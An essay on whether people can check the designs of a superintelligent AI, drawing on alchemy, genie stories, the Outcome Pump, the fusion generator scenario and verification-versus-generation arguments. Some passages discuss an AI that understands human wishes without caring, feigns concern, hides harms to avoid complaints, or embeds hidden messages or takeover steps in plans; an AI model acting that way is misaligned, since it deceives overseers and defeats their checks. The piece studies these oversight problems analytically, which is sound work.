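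Cryptography once had the same difficulty, and Windows on Theory compares the field before modern theory to alchemy. A code-maker needs to know that the intended reader can decode a message and that nobody else can. The first requirement is easy to check, but using the cipher does not show whether anyone else can read the message. German forces sent messages with the Enigma machine throughout the Second World War, and each one that arrived safely seemed to confirm that the system worked, although the Allies were reading many of them.

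Researchers may learn little from failed attempts in a field like this. If a recipe for gold did not work, an alchemist could blame the recipe, the heat of the furnace or the purity of the mercury. Developers of a trained AI system that misbehaves can likewise blame the method, the data or a bug, and try again with small changes. Each explanation may be reasonable, but without a theory to rule some of them out, people can keep using a hopeless method for a long time.

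Tests on present systems can rule out some bad proposals, because a method that cannot keep a weak system honest is unlikely to work on a strong one. So Yudkowsky and Soares go too far if they mean that researchers can't tell good proposals from bad ones at all. They also argue that the field has already failed to tell good plans from bad, even with honest humans and years to think. Their evidence is that researchers take seriously several plans that Yudkowsky and Soares consider poor. Supporters of those plans would disagree, so this evidence depends partly on Yudkowsky and Soares being right about the plans. Still, the dispute has gone on for years, and neither side has been able to settle it with an experiment.

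Medicine is in a better state because doctors, who often lack a theory of how a drug works, have trials with outcomes that everyone accepts, such as death. A ministry that could not follow the theory behind the ageing compound would still have some way to find out that it was wrong.

### An art longer than a life

Scott Alexander's short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) gives a different reason people might fail to understand something. A king's son is dying, and a soldier visits the alchemists' guild to ask for its best members. An alchemist explains why they cannot come.

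The Alchemist asks the soldier to imagine an art with two unusual features. Nobody can discover anything new in it without first mastering everything already known, and nobody can divide it among specialists. Each student has 70 years to study and can learn ten times as fast as the masters discovered. The first student has no teacher and leaves behind 70 years of research. The second learns this in 7 years and spends the other 63 on new research, which brings the total to 133. If *K*ₙ is the total after *n* students, then

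*K*ₙ₊₁ = *K*ₙ + (70 − *K*ₙ/10)

The part in brackets is the time left for research after the student has caught up. It shrinks with every generation and would reach zero at a total of 700 years, because learning what is known would then take all 70 years. Solving the equation gives *K*ₙ = 700 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). The third student brings the total to about 190; the story's figure of 200 is an arithmetic error. By the hundredth student the total is 699.98 years, and that student has less than a day for research.

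Better teaching raises the limit. If editors rewrote the books so that students learned twenty times as fast as the masters discovered, students could learn up to 1,400 years of discoveries. But the editors have to understand what they rewrite, and editing also takes time to learn. The guild has therefore trained teachers, and teachers of teachers, for thousands of years. Its members are now so close to the limit that they can do useful work only in the last hours of their lives, and they refuse to spend those hours helping a prince.

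An AI system would not face this limit, since it does not have to start again every 70 years and can copy what it has learned. It could reach designs that depend on a thousand years' worth of research. As with the Pythagorean triples proof, a person might be able to follow any one step but would not live long enough to follow them all.

Real subjects may not be like this. The Alchemist admits that architecture is not, because one builder can work on walls while another works on windows. A reader of the story commented that most fields that matter are easier to divide than the imaginary alchemy, but wondered whether this was selection bias. The worry is fair, because people would have made little progress in a subject that could not be divided, and it would not be among the fields we think of.

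Specialists have so far been able to divide the biology of ageing among themselves fairly well, but they might not be able to divide an explanation of the compound in the same way. But pharmacologists do not need to master everything the system knows to grasp the main reasons that one compound works, just as an engineer can learn why a bridge stands without repeating the history of engineering. The system might also be a far better teacher than any in the guild. If it could teach knowledge a hundred times faster than that knowledge was discovered, the ceiling in the story would be 7,000 years.

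Alexander's alchemists are looking for an elixir of immortality, but they need the elixir to live long enough to discover it. The ministry has a similar problem. If the compound works, the pharmacologists who take it may have centuries to find out why, but they would have to take it before they understood it.

The soldier is also in a position like the ministry's. He knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but admits he is no Caesar, so he accepts that a book may fail to teach a skill. But he cannot tell whether the guild is near its goal or merely has an excellent excuse for not reaching it. The guild has not yet produced the Stone, and the one alchemist it sent could not save the prince. The gold it pays in taxes smells odd and crackles, and a competent assayer might have investigated why.

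### The historians' objection

Historians of science object that this picture of alchemy is out of date. Lawrence Principe and William Newman, who edited the laboratory notebooks of the 17th-century alchemist George Starkey, describe much of alchemy as serious experimental work, with careful weighing and repeated trials. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* reflects this reassessment by treating alchemy as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry, though one that promised too much.

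The Economist's *Alchemists ancient and modern* points out that lead ore often contains silver, and silver ore often contains gold, so it was reasonable for alchemists to wonder whether lead slowly ripened into silver and silver into gold. Its criticism is that too many alchemists kept their theories after the evidence contradicted them.

Principe repeated one of Starkey's experiments to show how a capable person could go wrong. The recipe calls for heating gold with specially prepared mercury in a sealed flask, and the mixture can grow into a branching metallic shape like a small tree. Someone who already believed that metals ripen would naturally think the gold was growing. The observation was real and repeatable, but Starkey misinterpreted it.

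The comparison is more worrying because Starkey was careful and still misread what he saw in the flask. Present-day researchers therefore cannot expect to do better simply by being careful and honest. An AI system's unfamiliar design might mislead good scientists in the same way, by producing an effect that fits their existing ideas.

According to a LessWrong review of *The Secrets of Alchemy*, Principe's history of the subject, the old accusation of fraud finally discredited alchemy in the 18th century, although intellectual criticisms may have had wide influence among scholars. Public judgement of the alchemists' honesty did more to discredit alchemy than any decisive experiment. People may accept or reject an AI system's designs for similar reasons, and they could be wrong in either case.

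The comparison also leaves out the important fact that the alchemists had no one more knowledgeable to ask. Suppose a modern chemist had visited Starkey's laboratory and told him that no furnace would ever make gold. Starkey would have had no reason to believe it. But the chemist could have predicted how much weight tin would gain when heated in air, and Starkey could have checked this on a balance. After enough such predictions proved correct, Starkey would have had good reason to listen, and the chemist could have begun to teach him the theory behind them. People who consult a superintelligence would be in Starkey's place, but with much better instruments.

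How much this would have helped depends on what they wanted to know. Starkey could have tested the chemist's claims about metals in an afternoon, and might have learned enough chemistry in a few years to judge new ones himself. But if the chemist had also given him a medicine and promised that it was safe to take for thirty years, success with the tin would have been only weak evidence that the medicine was safe. Unless Starkey had also learned pharmacology, he would have had to wait thirty years to find out or take the chemist's word.

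## What genie stories show about wishes and hidden consequences

Even an honest chemist could have ruined Starkey's life by giving him exactly the medicine he asked for, if he had asked for the wrong thing. Stories about magic wishes are mostly about this kind of failure. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) applied these stories to machines that learn.

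In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a sergeant-major comes back from India with a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. A friend takes it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the friend's son works comes to tell the parents that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is sending £200 as compensation. The parents wish him back, hear his ghost knock at the door, and use their last wish to send it away.

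In the later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener concluded that magic is literal-minded and grants what you ask for, not what you intend. The father wished for money without asking that his son be spared, because it did not occur to him that the wish could kill his son. Wiener expected learning machines to be equally literal. If programmers set a machine to win a war game but left their own side's survival out of the definition of victory, it might win with a plan that killed everyone on that side.

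The sorcerer's apprentice in Goethe's poem, by contrast, knows what is wrong but cannot stop it. He enchants a broom to fetch water, sees the tub overflow and cannot remember the spell that stops the broom. The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example could stop his machines at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody will buy the bottles. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients with sound muscles cannot stand because they cannot sense their body's position. The ministry would be like the factory owner if the compound's harms took decades to appear.

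Engineers often protect against failure by choosing how a machine will fail, for instance by making a pump empty itself instead of bursting. Wiener thought this helped with dangers people understand but was nearly useless against those they have not recognised.

Wiener discussed something like the ageing compound. At a dinner with a group of doctors, the conversation turned to a radical treatment for old age that might postpone death indefinitely. Wiener found the prospect terrifying because people who could not support themselves would come to outnumber those who supported them. Almost every death would also become a doctor's decision, so patients might see their doctor as a future executioner. These consequences would follow even if the treatment did what the doctors wished for.

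### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) replaces the magic with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It has no mind, only a small time machine that keeps resetting time until the user gets a chosen outcome. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If an outcome would ordinarily have probability *p*, and the device resets time with probability *r* whenever it occurs, then its final probability is proportional to

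*p* × (1 − *r*)

If the user sets *r* at 99% for heads and 1% for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times as often as heads.

In the essay, a fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building, and you use a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump does not understand English, so you hold up her photograph for its scanners to identify her, and you make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body far from the building.

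Suppose that a firefighter had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her to the street, and that an explosion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of throwing her much farther. If the pump kept one in a million rescues but one in a hundred explosions, then by the formula, which does not include whether she survives, the explosion would become 100 times as likely as the rescue.

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button that almost always resets time when pressed. The button is meant to prevent outcomes the user would regret, but it only guards against those in which someone presses it. In the story, a burning beam falls and kills the user as they reach for the button. The user might also never find out that anything went wrong, which is the more worrying case for the ministry. A system that learned to avoid complaints could do so by producing only hidden harms.

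You might try to fix the wish by forbidding explosions. Then your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could forbid falls too, but you would also have to mention burns, terror and kidnapping. You would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour.

Adding more clauses to a wish does not solve the problem, because each clause covers only one result that you imagined and disliked. To cover every result, you would need a clause for every way events could go. People also leave out the most important clauses, because they never seriously consider plans they would find appalling. For example, you would not think to forbid blowing up the building, because a human rescuer would not think of doing it. Yudkowsky accepts that a finite description could capture everything a person values, but argues that it would be long. He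 concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

The essay sorts genies into three kinds. Some genies are too weak or too stupid to do much damage. With others no wish is safe, and the pump is one of these. The last kind shares your standards of judgement, so you could safely tell it to do what you should wish for, or say nothing at all. (What people should wish for, or would on reflection, is a hard question of its own.)

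This classification may leave too little room between dangerous genies and those that share all our values. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out limited tasks with limited effort, avoids unnecessary side effects and asks its users about unclear cases. Its designers would have to explain what counts as curing cancer without harming the patients, which is difficult but may be much easier than explaining all of morality. The pump is so dangerous partly because it always favours getting your mother farther away. A device that treated every distance beyond 50 metres from the building as equally good would be less likely to blow it up, although it could still drop her from a window.

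### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* divides advanced AI systems into four types. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own, possibly towards very distant goals. The fourth type, a tool, works more like ordinary software and has no goals of its own. *Tool AI* traces this idea to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whose example was Google Maps, which plots a route but leaves the driving to the user. Yudkowsky replied that tools would be hard to specify and make safe for much the same reasons as agents.

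The system that proposed the ageing compound is an oracle or a tool, since it only supplies instructions. The ministry can refuse to follow them, but a badly worded request is still dangerous. Bostrom points out that each type of system can imitate the others. If the ministry asks an oracle how to end ageing and follows the answer, the result may be the same as if it had ordered a genie to do it.

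A genie could also describe what it expects to happen and ask for confirmation before it acts. Bostrom calls this a genie with a preview. A preview would have saved the son in "The Monkey's Paw", because his father would have cancelled the wish for money on learning that it would come as compensation for the son's death.

Grace doubts that a preview would help as much when the outcome is large and complicated, because the genie has to summarise and choose which details to mention. If it knows that people would hate some feature of the outcome, it can avoid that feature without asking. If it doesn't realise they would mind, it will probably leave the feature out of the summary. The preview helps most when the genie suspects that something might matter to people but is not sure.

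People can use a preview without understanding the design. Someone in the 11th century could not have understood how refrigerants damage the ozone layer, but they could have understood a warning that more people would go blind or develop growths on their skin. The ministry could likewise act on a forecast of cancers and deaths. A forecast of how people who did not age would change their thinking about their children, or about promises made 300 years earlier, would be less useful, because the ministers might read all of it and still not know whether to welcome the changes.

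*Tools versus agents* describes a tool that lists plans for people to choose from. The first pages might contain only ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, and the good plans might not appear. The essay calls even this list useful, because people would see that the tool had misunderstood them and could correct it. But they would notice the mistake only because the plans were obviously terrible, and a list of plausible drugs with unfamiliar side effects would not reveal it.

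### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a user asks GPT-N, an imaginary future language model, to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design is what the user asked for, and it works as advertised. The user puts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean, cheap power.

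The user never asked whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention this. Once the design is in wide use, somebody is bound to work out the conversion, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home. Withdrawing the design won't undo this, because people already have copies of the plans.

Wentworth uses the case to argue against the idea that an AI system is safe if it only gives people information and lets them decide. A table saw is safe only if its operator uses it safely, which is usually good enough because people can see what a blade does to a hand. But people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, and they are least likely to notice the dangers in those problems. Wentworth compares people using such an AI to a two-year-old playing on top of a table saw. Either the AI is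 limited to what its users understand, which removes most of its value, or it has to help check that its answers are safe.

Somebody still has to think of the right questions, but Wentworth would rather the designers did this than the users. Designers could build in a check once, like the mechanism in some saws that stops the blade when it touches skin. If safety depends on the users, they have another chance to forget something with every use. If one request in a thousand produced a disaster because the user overlooked something, the chance of getting through 1,000 requests without a disaster would be about 37%, and the chance of getting through 10,000 would be less than 1 in 20,000.

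### Objections to the scenario

One commenter objected that no technology is inherently safe, so it is not worth pointing out that tool AI isn't either. Even a knife is dangerous in a baby's hands. People need to know how likely and how severe the harm would be. The commenter added that the usual argument for tool AI is only that a tool would not work against its users, which the fusion scenario does not contradict.

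Wentworth answered with a story about an aircraft whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. Putting a small rubber wheel on one of the levers solved the problem, and more careful pilots would not have solved it. Wentworth argued that an interface like the original makes accidents practically certain, so it makes sense to blame the design.

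The commenter found this clearer but still too strong. Accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and programmers already use software to catch their own mistakes. People could use AI systems in the same way, so that the chance of a disaster kept shrinking. This is a good reply to the calculation above, which assumes the risk never changes. If the risk started at one in a thousand per request and halved after every 1,000 requests, people could expect only two disasters, however long they went on, but the chance of having none would be about one in seven. Falling accident rates are reassuring when people can survive the early accidents and learn from them, which may not be possible with a design like the generator.

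Other commenters questioned whether the scenario could happen. One pointed out that a bomb-maker needs materials as well as plans, and that governments watch for the huge amounts of electricity involved. This is why crude nuclear weapons are rare even though the principles are public. The example therefore depends on the generator needing only ordinary parts. Another thought that a model trained to imitate human writing would be no more reckless than a typical human author. But if 99% of the people who invented such a generator saw the danger and kept quiet, the published instructions would all come from the remaining 1%, and a model asked for instructions would imitate an author who had missed the danger.

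A later comment treated the case as misuse. On this view, the AI did what its user wanted and did not try to seize power, but the world is in danger because everyone now has a very dangerous technology, so the remedy is to limit access to powerful models. Wentworth had already answered a similar proposal, that only the designers should use such a system, agreeing that access had to be restricted. But Wentworth thought this was not enough, because a small group of well-meaning people could ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs.

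Someone may publish a design only to help, and someone else may misuse it to build a warhead. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects people to discover some eventually, probably sooner with superintelligence, and argues that a perfectly obedient system could still do enormous harm in the wrong hands. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on what defences exist, so the same design could be safe to publish in one decade and disastrous in another.

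### Three ways to go wrong

Genie stories involve three mistakes that are easy to confuse. People can leave something they already care about out of a wish. They can fail to foresee a consequence that they would object to at once if somebody mentioned it. They can also fail to recognise a bad result even when they see it.

The father with the monkey's paw and the user of the Outcome Pump both made bad wishes. The person who requested the fusion generator instead failed to foresee that it could be made into a bomb. They could have added "and nobody must be able to make it into a bomb" to the request, but only if they had already thought of bombs. Asking a single question would have been enough to reveal the danger.

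Everyone in these stories recognises a bad result. The parents know that their son is dead, and everyone understands what a warhead does. A story works only if the characters, or at least the reader, find out what went wrong, so wish stories are a poor guide to harms that nobody notices. The Tang general who took his poisoning as a sign of progress is a better example of such harms.

The remedies also differ. A system that works out what people mean can correct a bad wish, and one that volunteers information can make up for poor foresight. But if the ministry cannot tell whether a result is bad, it may need to learn a lot before either system helps much.

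### Genies that understand

Present-day language models are not much like literal-minded genies. If you ask one how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire service, without needing to be told that you want her alive. Sceptics doubted the older picture of AI as a literal-minded genie even before these models existed. Ernest Davis's *Review of SuperIntelligence* (2014) disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to build into an AI. The introduction to an essay by Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice with Frankenstein and the Y2K bug among scares that have always found an audience. Pinker argues that stories of AI disaster project the psychology of dominant males onto intelligence. This is a fair criticism of tales like the one in the *Arabian Nights* where a fisherman frees a jinni who has vowed to kill his rescuer, but it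 does not apply to the broom or the Outcome Pump, which have no wish to dominate anybody.

Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, saying that critics had misread it. The essay was about how much information a system's goals would have to contain for the system to want what people want. It was never meant to show that a superintelligence could not understand or predict human values. A swindler may understand what an elderly customer hopes for and use that knowledge to rob them. Similarly, a system could know exactly what the ministry meant by "halts ageing" without trying to provide it.

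Yudkowsky is right that understanding a wish differs from caring about it. But language models usually act on what they understand, which is some evidence that training can make a system do what people intend. That evidence comes from requests where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it is much weaker for requests like the ministry's.

In the comments on Arbital's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a genie that usually predicts what instructions its user would give instead of asking. He argued that such a genie would need only a rough knowledge of people to predict that they would not order their own deaths, so its mistakes about their values should mostly be small and correctable. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for proposals people would approve might find a lethal one that they would approve by mistake.

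Yudkowsky (2015) illustrated another difficulty with ten barrels whose contents a person can see but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, so the AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth, but it holds white ones. The person thinks the AI made a stupid mistake, although its prediction was reasonable given the earlier barrels. Yudkowsky sees such cases as the reason to keep people involved. Christiano's argument is convincing for disasters as obvious as death, but the barrels show how a good predictor could still be wrong in a new situation, such as a society that does not age.

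But with the ageing compound, only the AI can look inside the barrel, so the ministry would have to correct mistakes it could not see.

### An adviser that understands and cares

If the system understood what the ministry wanted and sincerely tried to provide it, bad wishes would do little damage. The system would ask what the ministers meant or fill in what they had forgotten. Failures of foresight would also become less common, because a caring adviser would have mentioned the bomb without being asked and would warn the ministry about any cancers it expected. It could still overlook a harm, as a devoted doctor can, and some consequences may be impossible to predict.

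The failure to recognise a bad result would remain. In the discussion of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, one commenter proposed that an AI should help people get something only if it believes they want it and understand what it would lead to. With the generator, the AI would talk to the user until they grasped what home-made warheads would mean for society, which could take five minutes. The conversation about the compound might never end. The AI would then have to withhold a drug that could save millions of lives or accept the consent of people who did not know what they were agreeing to. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey.

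If the adviser really cared about people, it would seldom offer a bad drug, so the ministry's inability to recognise one would seldom matter. But the ministry would first have to find out whether the adviser cared. An adviser that understood people perfectly but cared nothing for them could ask the same thoughtful questions and give the same warnings about every danger the ministry could check.

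## Whether checking a design is easier than producing it

The ministry cannot see whether its adviser cares about people, but it may be able to check the adviser's designs. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that people who do not understand a design cannot verify its benefits by inspection. A common reply is that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many attempts but anyone can check a completed grid. If designs were like Sudoku grids, people could judge the work of a system far more capable than they are.

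### A puzzle about weights

Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Suppose you have six weights, of 13, 22, 27, 35, 44 and 58 grams, and you want to choose some that total 101 grams. You can include or leave out each one, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections, and you may have to try many of them. But if someone suggests 22, 35 and 44, you can check the answer with two additions.

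With 60 weights there would be 2⁶⁰ selections, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Checking a suggested selection would still take at most 59 additions. Some methods are faster than trying every selection, but nobody knows one that stays quick for every large puzzle of this kind.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the question "Does any selection total 101 grams?", the evidence is a selection with that total. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without evidence. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker could ignore the evidence and work out the answer.

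Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP. If so, there are yes-or-no problems that no method could quickly answer in every case, even though a computer could quickly check evidence that the answer is yes. No method could always find that evidence quickly either, because finding it would answer the question.

The definition of NP guarantees evidence only when the answer is yes. If you want 100 grams instead of 101, no selection of weights works, but showing someone a single selection would not prove this. You would have to show that the two heaviest weights together exceed 100 grams, that the other four total less than 100, and that no combination of those four brings either heavy weight to exactly 100. Nobody knows how to keep arguments like this short for large puzzles.

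### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In October 2026 an AI system solved a problem in the history of cryptography whose answer was hard to find but easy to check. Computers use equations called elliptic curves to sign messages and prove their identity. In 2000 the US standards body NIST published a set of these curves, each derived from a number called a seed. As Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts, the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds whose curves only it could break.

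The best available explanation for the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten it. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the current time.

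In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to check this. If you start the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 and cut its output into 20-byte blocks, the 1,842nd block is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

The match could hardly be a coincidence. A 20-byte seed can take 2¹⁶⁰ values, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Trying 10,000 blocks for every second of 1997 and 1998 would produce about 630 billion seeds, and the chance that any of them would match a given seed by accident is less than one in 10³⁶. People can therefore be sure the answer is right without trusting Claude or knowing how it found it.

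But people mainly wanted to know whether the curves were safe, and the origin of the seeds answers only part of that. Two cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, had described how the NSA might have found a curve with a secret weakness if it had about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that an agency free to choose any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, would have had only about 2³⁰ choices. This rules out Bernstein and Lange's method. Confidence that the curves have no other weakness still depends on more than 25 years in which experts have looked for one without success. (Part of the procedure also remains unexplained, because it yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.)

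The ministry could check some claims about the ageing compound in the same way. If the system produced a four-step route for making the compound from a cheap ingredient, chemists could test the route by following it, even though they could never have found it themselves.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who wrote the fusion generator scenario, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into examples like these. NP is by definition the set of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would mean only that some of those problems are harder to solve than to check.

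Wentworth's counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several people replied that the producer should have to supply evidence. If someone hands you a program and claims that it halts, you can ask for a proof, and reject the program if the proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter gave the example of numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but discovering that 8,633 is such a product is harder, and for numbers hundreds of digits long it can be practically impossible. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check is easy again.

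So the ministry should ask the system for evidence along with the compound. Anyone can check the factorization of 8,633 by multiplying the two primes, but it is hard to say what evidence would make the compound as easy to check.

The longest reply gave everyday examples of checking being easier than producing. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, and people who can't write software can tell that it is useful. The commenter compared Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is easy to make a 12-inch pile, but hard to judge whether a 6.0000001-inch pile is tall enough. A customer who received the second pile could ask for a taller one.

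Wentworth answered that this works less well if the producer may be trying to fool you, because the producer can look for cases that you will wrongly think are clear. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers do not have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. The commenter replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that people can delegate work to AI as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

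A meaningful chance of catching an error may be enough for a journal, because later researchers can find some of the errors it misses. That chance is much less reassuring for a ministry if most adults would take a lethal compound before anyone noticed the mistake.

Both sides agreed that verifying that an arbitrary program is secure is harder than writing a secure one, because the checker has to look everywhere for a weakness that an attacker can hide in one place. But the commenter pointed out that when someone has correctly identified a weakness, their claim is usually easy to confirm. The commenter found that laypeople could recognise the trick in some entries to a contest for malicious programs that look innocent fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. People might therefore use one AI system to find flaws in another's work. Debate between AI systems develops this idea further.

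Another participant objected that you could keep finding and fixing flaws this way without ever learning that none remained. Wentworth added that people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that were hard to confirm even after being pointed out, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. The commenter suggested looking for examples in fields where the truth eventually becomes known. For instance, an expert who says that a program has a weakness can prove it by breaking in, even if you cannot follow the reasoning.

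This is a good test for software, but a pharmacologist who thinks the compound will cause tumours after thirty years cannot demonstrate that now.

### The dispute with Christiano

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to whether checking a solution is easier than producing it. Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check. If so, people could hand alignment research to AI systems and judge the results, and even let those systems delegate parts of the work to others. Wentworth expects such research to be bad in ways the people who commissioned it would not notice.

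Wentworth offers household products as evidence. Someone who thoroughly researches a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator will usually find flaws that make their life worse and that they would gladly have paid to remove. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about one such product, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows cold air into the room, but it also pumps indoor air out through the hose, which draws in warm air from outside that someone standing in front of the unit doesn't feel.

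One commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, and usually found clever features when looking closer. A buyer with little time also doesn't need the best keyboard, only one worth the price.

Wentworth and the commenter could both be right about keyboards. People can easily tell that a keyboard types, but may take years to connect it with their sore wrists. As the commenter says, people get a lot of value from products they cannot fully judge, but this is partly because the flaws they miss are seldom deadly. The keyboard example does not show whether the flaws people miss in a superintelligence's products would also seldom be deadly.

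Wentworth also gave examples of questions whose answers people do not know how to check at all. Someone shopping for a refrigerator cannot write a test that only the best one for their long-term values would pass. If an AI system offered a proof that a particular refrigerator was the best, they could not tell whether the proof described their values correctly. A reader of a paper about a protein's role in inflammation can look for signs of invented data, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to show that its result is right.

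Another reader objected that these examples have little to do with NP. A computer can't choose a refrigerator because nobody has stated the problem in a form it could work on, not because the computation would take too long. The objection is correct, and it limits what the ministry can conclude from P ≠ NP. Somebody has to define exactly what counts as beneficial before anyone can ask how hard it is to check that the compound is beneficial.

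### Forty conditions

Even an exact statement can be very hard to check if it says that something never happens. The system can show that the compound can halt ageing by producing one group of people in whom it does, but to show that the compound is safe, it has to establish that no condition makes it harmful.

Suppose doctors list 40 yes-or-no conditions that might matter, such as whether a patient is pregnant, has a damaged kidney, takes a particular heart drug or carries a particular gene. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Even if everyone alive took the compound and no two people had the same combination, they would cover less than 1% of the combinations. With 60 conditions, there are about a million times as many.

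On the other hand, a single harmful combination is enough to refute the claim that there are none. If somebody reports that the compound stops the hearts of patients who have the gene and take the heart drug, doctors can check that combination and ignore the rest.

This is the same imbalance as in the puzzle about weights, where it is easy to show that some selection totals 101 grams but hard to show that none totals 100. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that seeing a plan does not make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message. The commenter thought it might be harder still to check whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world, presumably because that depends on how the plan would continue in response to whatever other people do.

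Understanding how a compound works can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. If pharmacologists knew that the compound could do harm only through pairs of conditions, they would have 780 pairs to examine, each with four combinations of yes and no, for a total of 3,120 cases. If they knew that it acted only in the liver, they could rule out most of those as well. But to know such things they would have to understand a good deal about how the compound works, and they don't. The second premise is therefore much more convincing for claims that a design is safe than for claims that it does something in particular.

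*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli as an example of one that takes a moment to make and years to check. We understand both foods fairly well, so an AI-designed compound that no human understands would be harder to check.

### Proofs that cover every case

People can sometimes establish that something never happens without trying every case. Suppose a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein has 40 switches, and its program uses them in a very complicated way to calculate a dose. If the program's last step replaces any dose above 10 milligrams with 10 milligrams, and nothing can bypass that step, then no setting of the switches can make the program order more than 10 milligrams. A person can know this without trying about a trillion settings or understanding how the rest of the program calculates the dose.

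Formal proofs can do the same for much more complicated claims. Like the Pythagorean triples proof, they may be far too long for a person to read, but the program that checks them can be short. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. They conclude that people need to understand the checker but not the system or the proof.

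In 2026 AI systems produced proofs of this kind for one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity, or thickness, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid does not compress or expand. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", so that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time.

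Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that a fluid flow can blow up under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with much help from AI, that a flow can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) describes this result in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, and it also has a version that a computer can check. Because computers can check these proofs, nobody has to read every step to know that the equations can blow up, though many mathematicians care more about understanding why they do.

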